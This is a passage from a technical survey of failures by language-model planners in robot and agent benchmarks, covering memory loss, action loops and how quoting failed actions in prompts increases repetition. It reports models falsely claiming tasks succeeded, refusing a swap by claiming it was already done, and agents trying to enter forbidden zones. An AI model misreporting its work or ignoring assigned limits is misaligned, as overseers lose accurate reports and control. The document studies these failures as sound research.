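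Overlooking one part of the task could explain many of GPT-5-mini's failures. Qwen left most of the task undone, so running out of steps seems a more likely cause of its failures. Even for GPT-5-mini, the score is only weak evidence that the planner overlooked something, because an agent that looks for an object and never finds it gets the same score as one that never looked.

### Facts that fall out of memory

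A planner can also keep its goal and lose track of what it has done about it. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, gave each robot in a mixed team its own language model. The team could include a fixed arm, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone. Before each action, robot $i$ receives its current observation, a shared plan from an elected leader, and this memory:

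$$h_i^t = \{(f_i^{t-k}, m_i^{t-k}, a_i^{t-k}) : k = 1, \dots, K\}$$

Here $f$ is feedback from the environment, $m$ is messages received and $a$ is the robot's own actions. The memory covers only the latest $K$ steps.

Suppose that $K = 5$ and that the robot checks a table at step 4 and finds it empty. The result stays in memory through step 9 and is gone at step 10. The system also keeps a map of the furniture and every object discovered so far, but an empty table adds no object to the map. At step 10, the robot therefore has no record of checking the table and may well search it again. The saved prompt would still contain the goal but not the record of the search, although someone watching might think the robot had forgotten what it was looking for.

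A larger $K$ wouldn't necessarily help. Yu and colleagues kept each robot's prompt short because, they argue, models can't reliably attend to everything important in a long one. Lengthening the history to preserve more facts therefore makes the model more likely to drop a condition. As a compromise, they have the robots hold a group discussion at fixed intervals, in which each robot summarizes a longer stretch of history and the leader combines the summaries into a new plan for every robot. The fact that the table is empty reaches the new plan if a robot mentions it and the leader includes it.

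Wang and colleagues' table of examples distinguishes "memory limitation", where the information has left the prompt through truncation or summarising, from "catastrophic forgetting", where the information is still in the prompt but the model no longer acts on it. More memory would help with the first problem but could make the second worse. Checking whether the prompt from the step where the error occurred still contains the information is enough to tell them apart.

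### A rule that stayed in the prompt

MECoBench provides a measured case of planners breaking a rule that they had in front of them. In its sequential tasks, each agent may enter only the rooms in its own zone, and the two agents pass objects to each other. The harness rejects any attempt to go elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report how often agents tried:

| Model | No messages | Messages to all | Leader assigns actions |
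|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.297 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.451 | 0.166 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.613 | 0.312 | 0.223 |

The measure is how often an agent tries to move outside its assigned region. The paper doesn't give the denominator, which could be all actions, all movements or all episodes, so the 0.613 for Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't necessarily mean 61.3% of its moves. The figures can still be compared, and with messages the small Qwen model's figure was about 18 times GPT-5.4's.

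The harness lists the allowed rooms in every prompt for an action, so forgetting doesn't explain these attempts. Whether a model follows the rule must also depend on more than the rule being in the prompt, because the list is the same with and without messages, yet messages cut the figure for Gemma4-31B nearly eightfold.

Planners most likely ignore the rule because it conflicts with the goal. An agent may need a cup that is in its teammate's zone. If it can send a message, it can ask for the cup. If it can't, fetching the cup itself is the obvious way to make progress, and only the list of allowed rooms forbids it. The results with a leader also fit this explanation. A leader gives each agent one concrete instruction for the current step, which leaves a weaker model less to work out, and all three open-weight models had their lowest figures under a leader.

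Some of the effect could come from how the errors were counted. Without messages, Gemma4-31B's success rate on these tasks fell from 82.3% to 17.7%. Unsuccessful episodes run longer, which leaves more time for forbidden moves. If the error figure is a count per episode, that would raise it.

Some attempts may not be disobedience. An agent that walks towards an object it can see through a doorway may not realise that the object is in another room. The prompt may also have been inconsistent. Liu and colleagues' published action rules list the allowed rooms, but a few lines later they let the agent walk directly to any room except the one it is in. If that line stayed in for the sequential tasks, a model that broke the restriction was following another part of its instructions. Asking the model which rooms it may enter when it breaks the restriction would show whether it had understood the list.

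### Believing that the job is done

A planner may also neglect a goal because it wrongly treats the goal as already achieved. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, tested this with a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room home. The language model received text descriptions, never images, and called tools such as "look around", "grab" and "place". It determined when the task was finished and ended it with a report on whether it had succeeded. Software then compared the report with the actual positions of the objects.

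The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. If the robot succeeded, it had to swap the mug and the cube. Its arm holds one object at a time, so the swap requires putting one of them in a temporary place. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Putting away (%) | Swapping (%) | Swap runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100 | 75.5 | 306 |
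| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 80 | 66.2 | 320 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 44.4 | 81 |

DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, including in about 75 swap runs that had failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported far more successes than they achieved. Claude 4 Sonnet had no failures to misreport, though 16 runs of one task is a small sample. Shaji and colleagues ran compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen to fit them on local hardware, and the compression may have made them perform worse.

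Sometimes, when asked to swap the mug and the cube, the model replied that it had already done so and refused to start, even though the robot hadn't moved. Shaji and colleagues counted a run as failed if the model still refused after ten requests. The success rates count both refusals and incorrect swaps as failures, so they don't show how much of GPT-4.1's drop from 100% to 44.4% came from refusing. Giving the swap task in a fresh conversation, with the objects in the same places, would help identify the cause of the refusals. If they stopped, the record of the first task probably caused them.

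False reports are much rarer in MECoBench, where agents wrongly announced completion in 1.0% to 1.5% of episodes, though such an announcement can mislead the whole team. MECoBench's prompt lists which parts of the goal are complete at every step, while Shaji and colleagues' robot had to judge that from its own observations and notes. The models and tasks also differ, so the progress report may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

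When a model wrongly labels a task as successful, the mistake can affect later tasks. Shaji and colleagues' system stores a report of each task in a searchable memory, and the model itself labels the task a success or failure. If it labels a failed swap a success, the report is stored as an example to follow. They suspect that this is why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping as its memory filled up.

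### Taking the instruction too literally

The opposite error appeared in the same experiment. The first task was "Please put all the objects away into the shelf", and many of the models tried to pick up the large television in the living room. The simulator didn't allow it, so the models recorded a failure and then put away the mug, the box and the cube as intended.

This had little effect on the success rate because the attempt took only a few steps, but a real robot that tried to lift a television could do some damage. The phrase "all the objects" does include the television. The models missed an unstated limit that any person would have supplied, although in a log the mistake would look like choosing the wrong object. Shaji and colleagues attribute it to missing knowledge about what the robot can do with each thing in the room. Telling the model that the television is too heavy would test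 their explanation, and naming the three objects in the request would test whether the word "all" caused the mistake.

The model packing the backpack left out the shears despite an explicit request because it judged them irrelevant, whereas the models in the television example followed the wording when they should have overruled it. Prompting the planner to follow every instruction to the letter might get the shears packed, but it would also send the robot back to the television.

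### When the plan is right and the robot ignores it

An agent can ignore an instruction even though its planner understood it. In the *WatchAct* benchmark (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches a video of a person at a table and then follows a request that depends on what the person did, such as putting back whatever they moved. In one part of the study, the researchers replaced the planner with a correct plan, which they gave to the controllers one command at a time.

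The best controller was π0.5, a trained policy that turns camera images and a written command into arm movements. Given correct plans, it completed 21.5% of the simulated tasks. In one episode, it put a white bottle on a wooden tray instead of in a basket. In another, it picked up the correct blue box but took it to the wrong basket. In a third, it had to return the objects a person had taken out of a basket, but it also put in one that the person had never moved.

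Li and colleagues say that such errors often come from strong biases in the training data, which lead the controller to rely on "visual bias" instead of the instruction. In other words, it repeats the actions that usually went with similar scenes in training. They base this interpretation on example episodes and earlier work, and didn't test it by varying the command. Their main results are compatible with it. π0.5 succeeded 47.1% of the time on tasks that resembled its training data, but only 10.6% of the time on tasks with new instructions and new objects. Because both the words and the objects changed, the drop doesn't show which change caused it.

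Seeing the bottle on the tray isn't enough to tell whether the planner or the arm made the mistake. Comparing the command the harness sent with what the arm did shows which one did. A benchmark that reports only whether the whole task succeeded counts both kinds of mistake together.

Even without image input, planners can favor an action regardless of what is in the prompt. The small Qwen model in the Cleanup game kept choosing the cleaning beam even when, according to its prompt, no dirt was visible.

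### Changing only the words

Success rates are a poor way to detect a habit, because the habit and the instruction often lead to the same choice. Suppose a phone and an apple are on a table, and a planner asked for the phone picks it in 90% of runs and the apple in 10%. If the planner still picks the phone in 70% of runs when asked for the apple, with nothing else changed, then most of its earlier success had little to do with the request.

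We can put a number on this. Let $p(a \mid x, g)$ be the probability that the planner chooses action $a$ in situation $x$ when the goal is $g$. The effect of changing the goal to $g'$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| p(a \mid x, g) - p(a \mid x, g') \right|.$$

$D$ is 0 if changing the goal doesn't change the planner's choices, and 1 if the two sets of choices don't overlap. In the example it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$. A planner that always picked the requested object would score 1. The test only makes sense where the two goals require different actions. If both objects are behind a closed door, for example, the planner has to open it whichever one was requested.

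MECoBench includes an experiment of roughly this kind, although it changes the hints rather than the goal. Liu and colleagues kept the true locations in the list of places where each object might be, but added false ones until they made up 30% of the list. GPT-5-mini's success rate when working alone fell from 90.6% to 76.0%, even though the runs with false hints allowed 80 steps instead of 60. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 85.4% to 78.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 58.3% to 54.2%. So the text did influence these planners' actions. The most successful of the three lost the most, perhaps because it relied more on the hints or just because it had more successes to lose.

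In WatchAct, the wording of the request also affected planners. Some requests describe positions from the camera's point of view and others from the person's, as in "the cup on the human's left". At the same camera angle, GPT-5.4 produced fewer correct plans for requests that used the person's point of view. The gap was 19.5 percentage points at one angle and 11.0 at another. The model seems to take these phrases into account but get the geometry wrong. If it ignored them, it should do about equally well on both kinds of request, unless the tasks themselves differed in difficulty.

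DynaHMRC's tasks go further and change the goal itself partway through a run. In Yu and colleagues' introductory example, the team is collecting a phone when the request changes to an apple, and the fixed arm has to take the phone back out of the tray. A robot that kept looking for the phone might seem to be ignoring the new goal when it could be acting on messages about the phone still in its memory. Testing each goal in a separate run that starts with an empty memory would rule out that explanation.

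## How often do planners repeat an action that is not working?

A robot that has lost its record of checking an empty table may well check it again. One extra trip does little harm, but an agent in an action loop can keep repeating itself until it runs out of steps. Published figures for how common loops are range from 0% of actions to more than 60% of episodes, partly because models differ and partly because researchers define loops differently.

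### Three ways to count

Suppose a robot holding a plate in one hand and a bowl in the other has to open a cupboard. As in MECoBench, it can't do this with both hands full. The last three columns show which steps count as repetition under three definitions.

| Step | Action | Result | Same action as the step before | Same action, nothing changes | Repeated cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step forward | Closer to the cupboard | | | |
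| 2 | Step forward | At the cupboard | yes | | |
| 3 | Open cupboard | Still shut | | | |
| 4 | Open cupboard | Still shut | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Walk to table | At the table | | | |
| 6 | Walk to cupboard | At the cupboard | | | |
| 7 | Walk to table | At the table | | | yes |
| 8 | Walk to cupboard | At the cupboard | | | yes |
| 9 | Put bowl on worktop | One hand free | | | |
| 10 | Open cupboard | Open | | | |

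The totals are two, one and three. Counting exact repeats includes step 2, even though that step brought the robot closer. Requiring that nothing changes excludes step 2 but misses the pointless walking back and forth.

The last column follows *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for how agents improve, or fail to improve, during an episode. It defines a cycle as a stretch of actions that starts and ends in the same state and passes through no state twice on the way. The shortest cycle is a single action that changes nothing. A cycle counts as a loop only when the agent goes straight through the same cycle again, so the first pass is free. The *loop ratio* is

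$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{actions in repeated cycles}}{\text{all actions}},$$

which gives $3/10 = 0.3$ here.

The pseudocode in the appendix of *TIDE* doesn't quite match this definition. Run as written, it would find only the repeat at step 4 and give 0.1. It looks for a new cycle at every step, so while the robot walks back and forth, the cycle that starts at the table keeps replacing the one that starts at the cupboard. If the program used for the published figures works the same way, those figures leave out every loop longer than one action.

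Step 10 uses the same action as steps 3 and 4, but it's a sensible retry because the robot now has a free hand. A retry can also make sense when nothing has changed, if the outcome is partly a matter of luck. A real gripper may miss a cup once and catch it the next time. Let $q$ be the initial probability that a grasp can't work at all, and $p$ the chance that each attempt succeeds if it can. After $n$ failures in a row, the probability that it can't work is

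$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^n}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, this is 18% after one failure, 47% after three and 88% after six, so a second attempt is reasonable but a seventh is hard to defend. In a simulator where every action works once its preconditions hold, $p = 1$ and a single failure shows that a precondition is unmet.

### Loop ratios in text worlds

*TIDE* tested 17 models, the newest from 2025, in five text-only environments: Blocksworld, FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole), Sudoku, AlfWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (finding and buying a product). The table gives loop ratios in per cent for seven of the 17 models.

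| Model | AlfWorld | WebShop | FrozenLake | Sudoku | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.4 | 17.5 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.3 | 36.7 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 34.3 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
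| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

By this measure, the strongest models of 2025 had almost stopped looping. Larger models in a family tend to loop less, though not as consistently as *TIDE* suggests. In FrozenLake, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter one. Reasoning before each action reduced the small Qwen model's looping in FrozenLake and WebShop but increased it in the other three environments. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved at least 97% of the puzzles in each of Blocksworld, FrozenLake and Sudoku, but in AlfWorld it looped in nearly a tenth of its actions and completed only half the tasks.

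AlfWorld is the closest of the five to robot planning. Most models had low loop ratios in it, but GLM-4-32B failed 62% of the tasks with a loop ratio of 0.0%. Some of those failures may not have involved repetition, but the measure could also have missed some repetition. An agent that searches the same four rooms in a different order each time can make no progress and still have a loop ratio of zero, because it never repeats a cycle exactly.

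To relate loops to performance, *TIDE* uses a score that rewards solving tasks early. If $P_t$ is the share of tasks solved within $t$ steps and $T$ is the step limit, the score is

$$\text{AUV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{P_t + P_{t+1}}{2}.$$

For four models in FrozenLake, tasks with more looping had lower scores, although some tasks with little looping also had low scores. *TIDE* concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary for good performance, but the correlation does not establish this. Solving a task ends the episode, so an agent that is failing for some other reason has more steps in which to loop, and a hard task could cause both the looping and the failure. Breaking the loops and changing nothing else would show how much looping itself lowers scores.

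How often an agent loops depends on the environment as well as the model. *TIDE* also analysed recordings of agents that operate computers by clicking and typing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 1.4% of its actions looping in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 21.6% in a similar set for Windows. GPT-4o, working with a second model that located where to click, spent 36.8% of its actions looping in OSWorld. The analysis treated two screenshots as the same state when their image encodings were at least 0.999 similar, so it might have missed small visible changes, such as a ticked box.

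### Loops in navigation and household tasks

Agents that navigate from camera images loop far more. In *VLN-MME*, Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025) gave multimodal models written directions through a building, such as to go down the stairs and stop beside a certain door. At each step, the model received four camera views with numbered markers on the places it could go next, and it either chose a number or stopped. A run succeeded if it ended within three metres of the goal.

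Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, failed 148 of the 200 runs examined when given a written map of the places it had discovered. In 17 failures the output was faulty, and the other 131 were navigation errors. Looping, meaning repeated visits to the same viewpoints, accounted for 106 of the navigation errors (81%).

The model also looped in 42 of its 52 successful runs, or 81%, the same rate as in its failed runs, so looping can't by itself explain why one run failed and another succeeded. The location of the loop may matter more, because the successful runs typically looped near the target and then stopped. Only two of the 52 successful runs were free of faults. GPT-5 did somewhat better with the same kind of agent, succeeding in 34% of runs against Qwen's 26%, but Zhao and colleagues don't break down its errors.

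*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of 12 models in 17 environments, ranging from mazes and jigsaws to a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 46.6% success on the easy versions and 26.0% on the hard ones. GPT-4.1 labelled the kinds of failure in the record of each episode and found action looping in more than 60% of episodes overall, and in 87% of those by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens.

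These percentages can't be compared with the loop ratios, because an episode counts as looping if it contains even one loop. The cupboard robot's episode has a loop ratio of 0.3, but it would count as one looping episode out of one, or 100%. The label is also broad, because Wang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to include nearly identical actions, movements by the same amount each time, and continued use of a tool that wasn't working. Under that definition, a model that keeps rotating an object by 45 degrees and overshooting is looping, even though the object is in a new position each time.

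In household tasks, loops compete with other kinds of failure. Swain, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualEnv*, tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3 Opus, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in a simulator built on a commercial game engine. They sorted the failures into six classes:

| Class of failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Visiting the same rooms again without finding the target | 30.4 |
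| Pursuing an object that doesn't exist | 18.5 |
| Wrong belief about an object's state | 15.2 |
| Poor coordination between agents | 14.1 |
| Physically impossible sequence of actions | 12.0 |
| Confusing similar objects | 9.8 |

Exploration loops were the largest class of failure but made up less than a third of the total. Swain and colleagues don't state how many failures they classified or break the classes down by model. The percentages would fit a total of 92, with 28 exploration loops, and a sample that small leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Every model did worst at finding an object, which fits the idea that searching is a problem. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 70% of those runs and Llama 4 in 40%, compared with 88% and 64% on the task of watching television.

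The rooms in these loops don't have to come in a fixed order, so the loop ratio would miss many of the loops. That may be why household agents appear to loop rarely in AlfWorld but often in VirtualEnv, although the models and tasks also differ.

### Stopping the episode in the middle of a loop

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly models are stuck, which a loop rate doesn't show, by starting them off inside a loop. They ran GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and other models on web tasks, used a script to find episodes with repeated actions, and checked by hand that the agent was at fault and not the website. From these episodes they saved the complete prompt at two points, after the agent had taken the same action three times and after six. They chose three because they thought a person would normally have tried something else by then.

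Each model in the test received a saved prompt and produced one thought and one action. A judge model, o4-mini, gave the answer one of three grades:

- The top grade went to a model that acknowledged the repetition and did something else.
- A model that did something else without mentioning the repetition got the middle grade, since it might have escaped by chance.
- The bottom grade was for taking the same action again without noticing.

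The table gives the share of answers with the bottom grade for nine of the models.

| Model | Repeated the action again (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 21.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 |

DeepSeek's figure is incomplete because some prompts were too long for the model. Most models changed course more than half the time, but typically about a third of the answers continued a loop that was plainly visible in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor. The judge's grades are only moderately reliable. They matched human grades 76% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark, which also covers other kinds of error. It is easier to judge whether an action repeats the last one than to judge most of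 that sample.

The figures don't measure how often a model would enter a loop by itself, because the models were mostly continuing histories that other models had written. A model that would never click a dead button three times by itself could still do badly when given a history that contains those clicks. The results also combine the prompts from the third and sixth repetitions. If GPT-4o had the same 34.5% chance of repeating itself every time, it would make four more repeats only about 1.4% of the time ($0.345^4$), and long loops would be rare. They would be much more common if that chance grew with each repetition. Separate figures for three and six repetitions would help show which is right. All these tasks took place on web pages, so the test also needs repeating with robots or game characters.

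### How an agent gets into a loop

In one saved episode, the agent kept repeating a failed action because it misdiagnosed the problem. It had to find an order from 19 April 2023 in a list spread over several pages. It clicked a button that didn't exist, nothing happened, and it clicked the same button twice more. To explain the three clicks, it wrote that the order had to be on page 2, then on page 1, then on page 2 again. The model treated the missing order as evidence that it was on the wrong page, when the problem was the button. In the top-graded answer, the model noted that the click had done nothing and tried another button.

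The cupboard robot could go wrong in the same way. If the planner concludes that the door is stuck, pulling again is a natural next step, but if it concludes that the robot's hands are full, it will have the robot put something down. A shut door fits both explanations, so a message such as "cannot open, both hands full" would help the planner a lot.

Sometimes the planner doesn't detect that an action has failed. Wang and colleagues removed the written feedback from four of their environments, including the mazes, so that only the pictures showed whether a move had worked. Average success fell for all four models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a robot walks into a wall, the new picture is the same as the last one, and the planner has to detect that nothing changed before it can work out the cause.

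Misreading the scene leads to longer loops. Zhao and colleagues traced 37 of the 106 looping failures to the agent not recognising which part of the building it was in, 30 to trouble with stairs and 25 to trouble detecting objects. In one run, the agent got close to its destination downstairs and then kept circling on the staircase. The model may draw the same wrong conclusion each time it returns to the same view. On 25 routes that every open model had failed, the researchers let Qwen2.5-VL-7B ask a second model for guidance when it got into difficulty. Qwen completed 13 of them, so it could evidently carry out the moves once it had a better idea of where to go.

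An agent can also return to something it has already dealt with. In a successful run, the same model correctly identified the treadmill it was supposed to reach, walked away from it, and came back before stopping. This mistake can be worse in household tasks with several identical objects. Suppose a robot has to put two identical bottles in a cupboard. After it puts away the first, the planner refers to "the bottle" again, and the harness matches the words to the one in the cupboard. The robot takes that bottle out and puts it back while the second stays on the table. Every action is legal and makes sense as a step in putting a bottle away. The mistake would be obvious in a log that gave each bottle its own number.

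Finally, some models seem to fall back on a default action when unsure, much as the small Qwen model kept firing the cleaning beam in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues suspect this because immediate repetition was most common when the prompt contained only the current turn. Giving the models more history reduced these repeats, but success improved only up to about four turns of history and fell when the prompt included the whole episode. In the frozen web episodes, including the record of three or six identical failures in the prompt often didn't help, and a row of identical actions may even make another repeat more likely.

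## Why does seeing an action fail not stop the planner repeating it?

A planner may repeat a failed action because it does not understand the error, or because the action is already in its prompt. Gumaan (2026) tested the second explanation in *Feedback That Backfires*. Most harnesses copy the failed action into the prompt word for word and add the error message after it. Language models tend to repeat text already in the prompt, so the record of a failure could make the same action more likely.

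### Measuring the effect of a failure record

Gumaan built a simulated office with 12 software tools for jobs such as looking up a contact or adding a calendar event. Each test item takes a correct call to a tool and changes one thing so that it fails, for example by writing "find_contacts" instead of "find_contact". Gumaan computes the probability that the model's next output is the failed call, first with a prompt that ends before the attempt and then with the attempt and its error message added. The model doesn't take any actions in this test.

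Let $C$ be the first prompt, $a$ the failed action and $e$ the error message. The *corrective gain* is the fall in the action's log-probability once the prompt records the failure:

$$G = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C, a, e).$$

The gain is positive when the record makes a repeat less likely, as it should, and negative when the record makes a repeat more likely. Gain is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by $e \approx 2.72$.

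A failure record adds the action's wording to the prompt, and it also states that the action failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan used a neutral reply $n$, which acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked. Adding and subtracting $\log p(a \mid C, a, n)$ gives

$$-G = \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C, a, n) - \log p(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid C, a, e) - \log p(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

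The copying term is the effect of having the action's wording in the prompt. The meaning term is the effect of adding that the action failed. In a model that learns from error messages, the meaning term should be large and negative.

The gain was negative in all six models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or about −1.03 per token (a token is a word or part of one). The copying term accounted for 83% of the harm. The meaning term also had the wrong sign, so the error message itself made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument. In a second test, with short Python programs and real error output, the gain per token was about the same. There the error message pushed the models away from the failed program, but only weakly. In one model it lowered the program's log-probability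 by 0.7 nats, while copying raised it by 71.

Suppose a planner's command is five tokens long and has a probability of 0.001. At the average effect of 1.03 nats per token, its log probability would rise by $5 \times 1.03 = 5.15$ nats. This would multiply the probability by $e^{5.15} \approx 172$, to about 0.17.

An effect of this size can only occur with actions that were unlikely to begin with, because the same calculation would raise a command's probability from 0.01 to 1.7, which is impossible. Gumaan's failed calls were planted mistakes that the models would almost never have made by themselves. Their log-probability rose by 17.38 nats on average, so their typical starting probability can't have been above $e^{-17.38}$, or about 3 in 100 million.

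A failed call can become more probable without the model repeating it. Under *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable next token, the models would have repeated the failed call on 19% of items on average, whereas before the attempt they would have written that call on 0%. The repeat rate was 43% for the smallest model and 0% for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

Gumaan then varied the record in the two models SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B:

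- When the prompt showed the same call failing twice, its log-probability was 3.33 nats higher than after one failure. After three failures it was 4.03 nats higher, so most of the extra effect came with the second.
- Making the error message longer or shorter had no clear effect, even when the long version named the argument that the model should have used.

A more helpful message such as "cannot open, both hands full" may therefore do little to stop a model this small from repeating itself.

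### Four remedies

If copying causes the repeats, the harness can change how it records a failure. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B act by itself on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each and greedy decoding, and compared the usual record with four alternatives and one combination:

| What the harness does after a failure | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
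|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the action and the error (usual method) | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Describes the failure without quoting the action | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Quotes the action but blocks the model from writing it again | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Describes the failure and blocks the action | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Deletes the failed step | 80 | 67 | 33 |

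Instead of quoting the failed call, the harness can describe the error, for example as an unrecognised argument name. It already has to identify the error to report it. With the planted mistakes, replacing the quoted call with a description removed 76% of the harm, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's wording. This may be harder for robots. An office call is long enough to describe without repeating most of it, but it's difficult to report that "open cupboard" failed without writing "open" or "cupboard".

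As the model writes a call, the block stops it from producing the last token of any call that has already failed. This prevents exact repeats but doesn't make the model choose a different approach. In one run, Qwen wrote a badly formed call to save a number to a file. Under the usual method, it made the same call five times. With the block, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message to the end as an extra argument.

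A robot's harness could get the same effect by removing the failed skill from the menu, but it would need to restore the skill when circumstances change. A permanent block would stop the robot with both hands full from trying "open cupboard" again after it has put the bowl down, when the skill would work.

Telling the model not to repeat a failed call does little to prevent repetition because the call stays in the prompt. With the planted mistakes, the instruction slightly raised the call's log-probability, by 0.07 nats. In the free runs, the fall from 31% to 24% could be chance. But the model solved 14 of the 24 tasks with the instruction and 10 without it, the only improvement in success in the table. Gumaan doesn't explain this result. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

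Deleting the failed step turned out to be the worst remedy, though by the first test it should have been the best, because it removes the wording and returns the probability to where it was. In a free run, the failed call is the one to which the model gave the highest probability, and deletion restores the exact prompt that led to it. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same call. The 80% figure is close to the maximum for six steps, because a run with one success and then five identical failures has four repeats among its five failed actions. A model that samples its answers at random would vary more, but it would still be as likely to pick the failed action as it was the first time.

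Some harnesses remove the record of a failed action by default. In MECoBench, a failed action drops out of the prompt after one step unless an agent has written it down. A planner that tries something else for a step can then return to the failed action, with nothing in the prompt to show that it failed.

### Planted mistakes and the model's own

Two months later, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) repeated the measurement with eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters playing Sokoban (pushing boxes around a small room), Connect Four and Othello. With planted mistakes, the average gain was again negative, at −1.38 nats per token, and copying again accounted for nearly all of it. Results varied much more between models than before. Four had a clearly negative gain, three showed no clear effect, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a failed move. Without Qwen3-0.6B,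 the average would be about −0.70.

The gain was clearly negative for illegal moves, such as walking into a wall, but not for legal moves that lost the game. In a separate Sokoban test with a different prompt format, recording an illegal action multiplied its probability in Qwen2.5-1.5B by about 46 (an increase of 3.82 nats in log-probability).

The most important result came from a change in how Gumaan chose the failed moves. When the failed move was one of the model's own top three choices, the gain became positive, at +1.34 nats per token. The record now did what it was supposed to do. Across all the items, the relationship between a move's probability before and after the record was roughly

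$$\log p_{\text{after}} \approx c + 0.18 \log p_{\text{before}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and both log-probabilities are per token. If one single-token move was ten times as likely as another before the attempt, then after a failure record it would be only about $10^{0.18} \approx 1.5$ times as likely. Writing a move into the prompt pulls its probability towards a middling level. Unlikely moves rise and likely moves fall. A description that leaves out the move preserves more of the original preference, with 0.75 in place of 0.18.

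The next table gives the share of items on which greedy decoding would produce the failed move.

| Move's probability before the attempt | Before the attempt (%) | After quoting the move and the error (%) | After a description only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Above 30% | 91 | 38 | 60 |

The second row usually applies to a planner in a loop, because the planner chose the failed action itself. Seeing the failure helps, but the model still repeats the action 38% of the time. Everything that led it to choose the action, such as the goal and the layout of the room, is still in the prompt. For these actions, quoting the failure works better than describing it, which is the opposite of the advice from the office experiment.

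Most of the histories in the frozen web episodes came from other models, so some of the repeats may belong in the first row, where a model copies an action it would never have chosen itself.

Two of the models also played the games freely, and 81% of their moves were rejected. With the usual record, 72% of failed moves repeated an earlier failed move. The share was 71% with the instruction not to repeat, 75% with a description and 94% with deletion. Blocking failed moves cut it to 3%, but 79% of moves were still illegal because the models replaced blocked moves with other illegal ones.

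Gumaan also compared five published versions of one model, OLMo 2 1B, to find when in training the problem appears. The version trained only to predict text already had a negative gain (−0.52 nats per token). Most of this negative gain disappeared after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. This fits the idea that models learn to copy while training to predict text and that later training can weaken the habit, though the evidence comes from a single small model.

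### Do larger models copy too?

Within each model family in the office experiment, the larger model had the smaller gain. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives values from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on the 38 billion figure.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested somewhat larger models on a simpler problem. The model chooses between coloured buttons that give different average rewards, and its prompt lists its earlier presses and the reward for each. To test for copying, they wrote random histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion version did so only 14% of the time. The researchers point out that models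 trained to imitate recorded behaviour have a similar bias, and they suspect that the copying comes from training on existing text.

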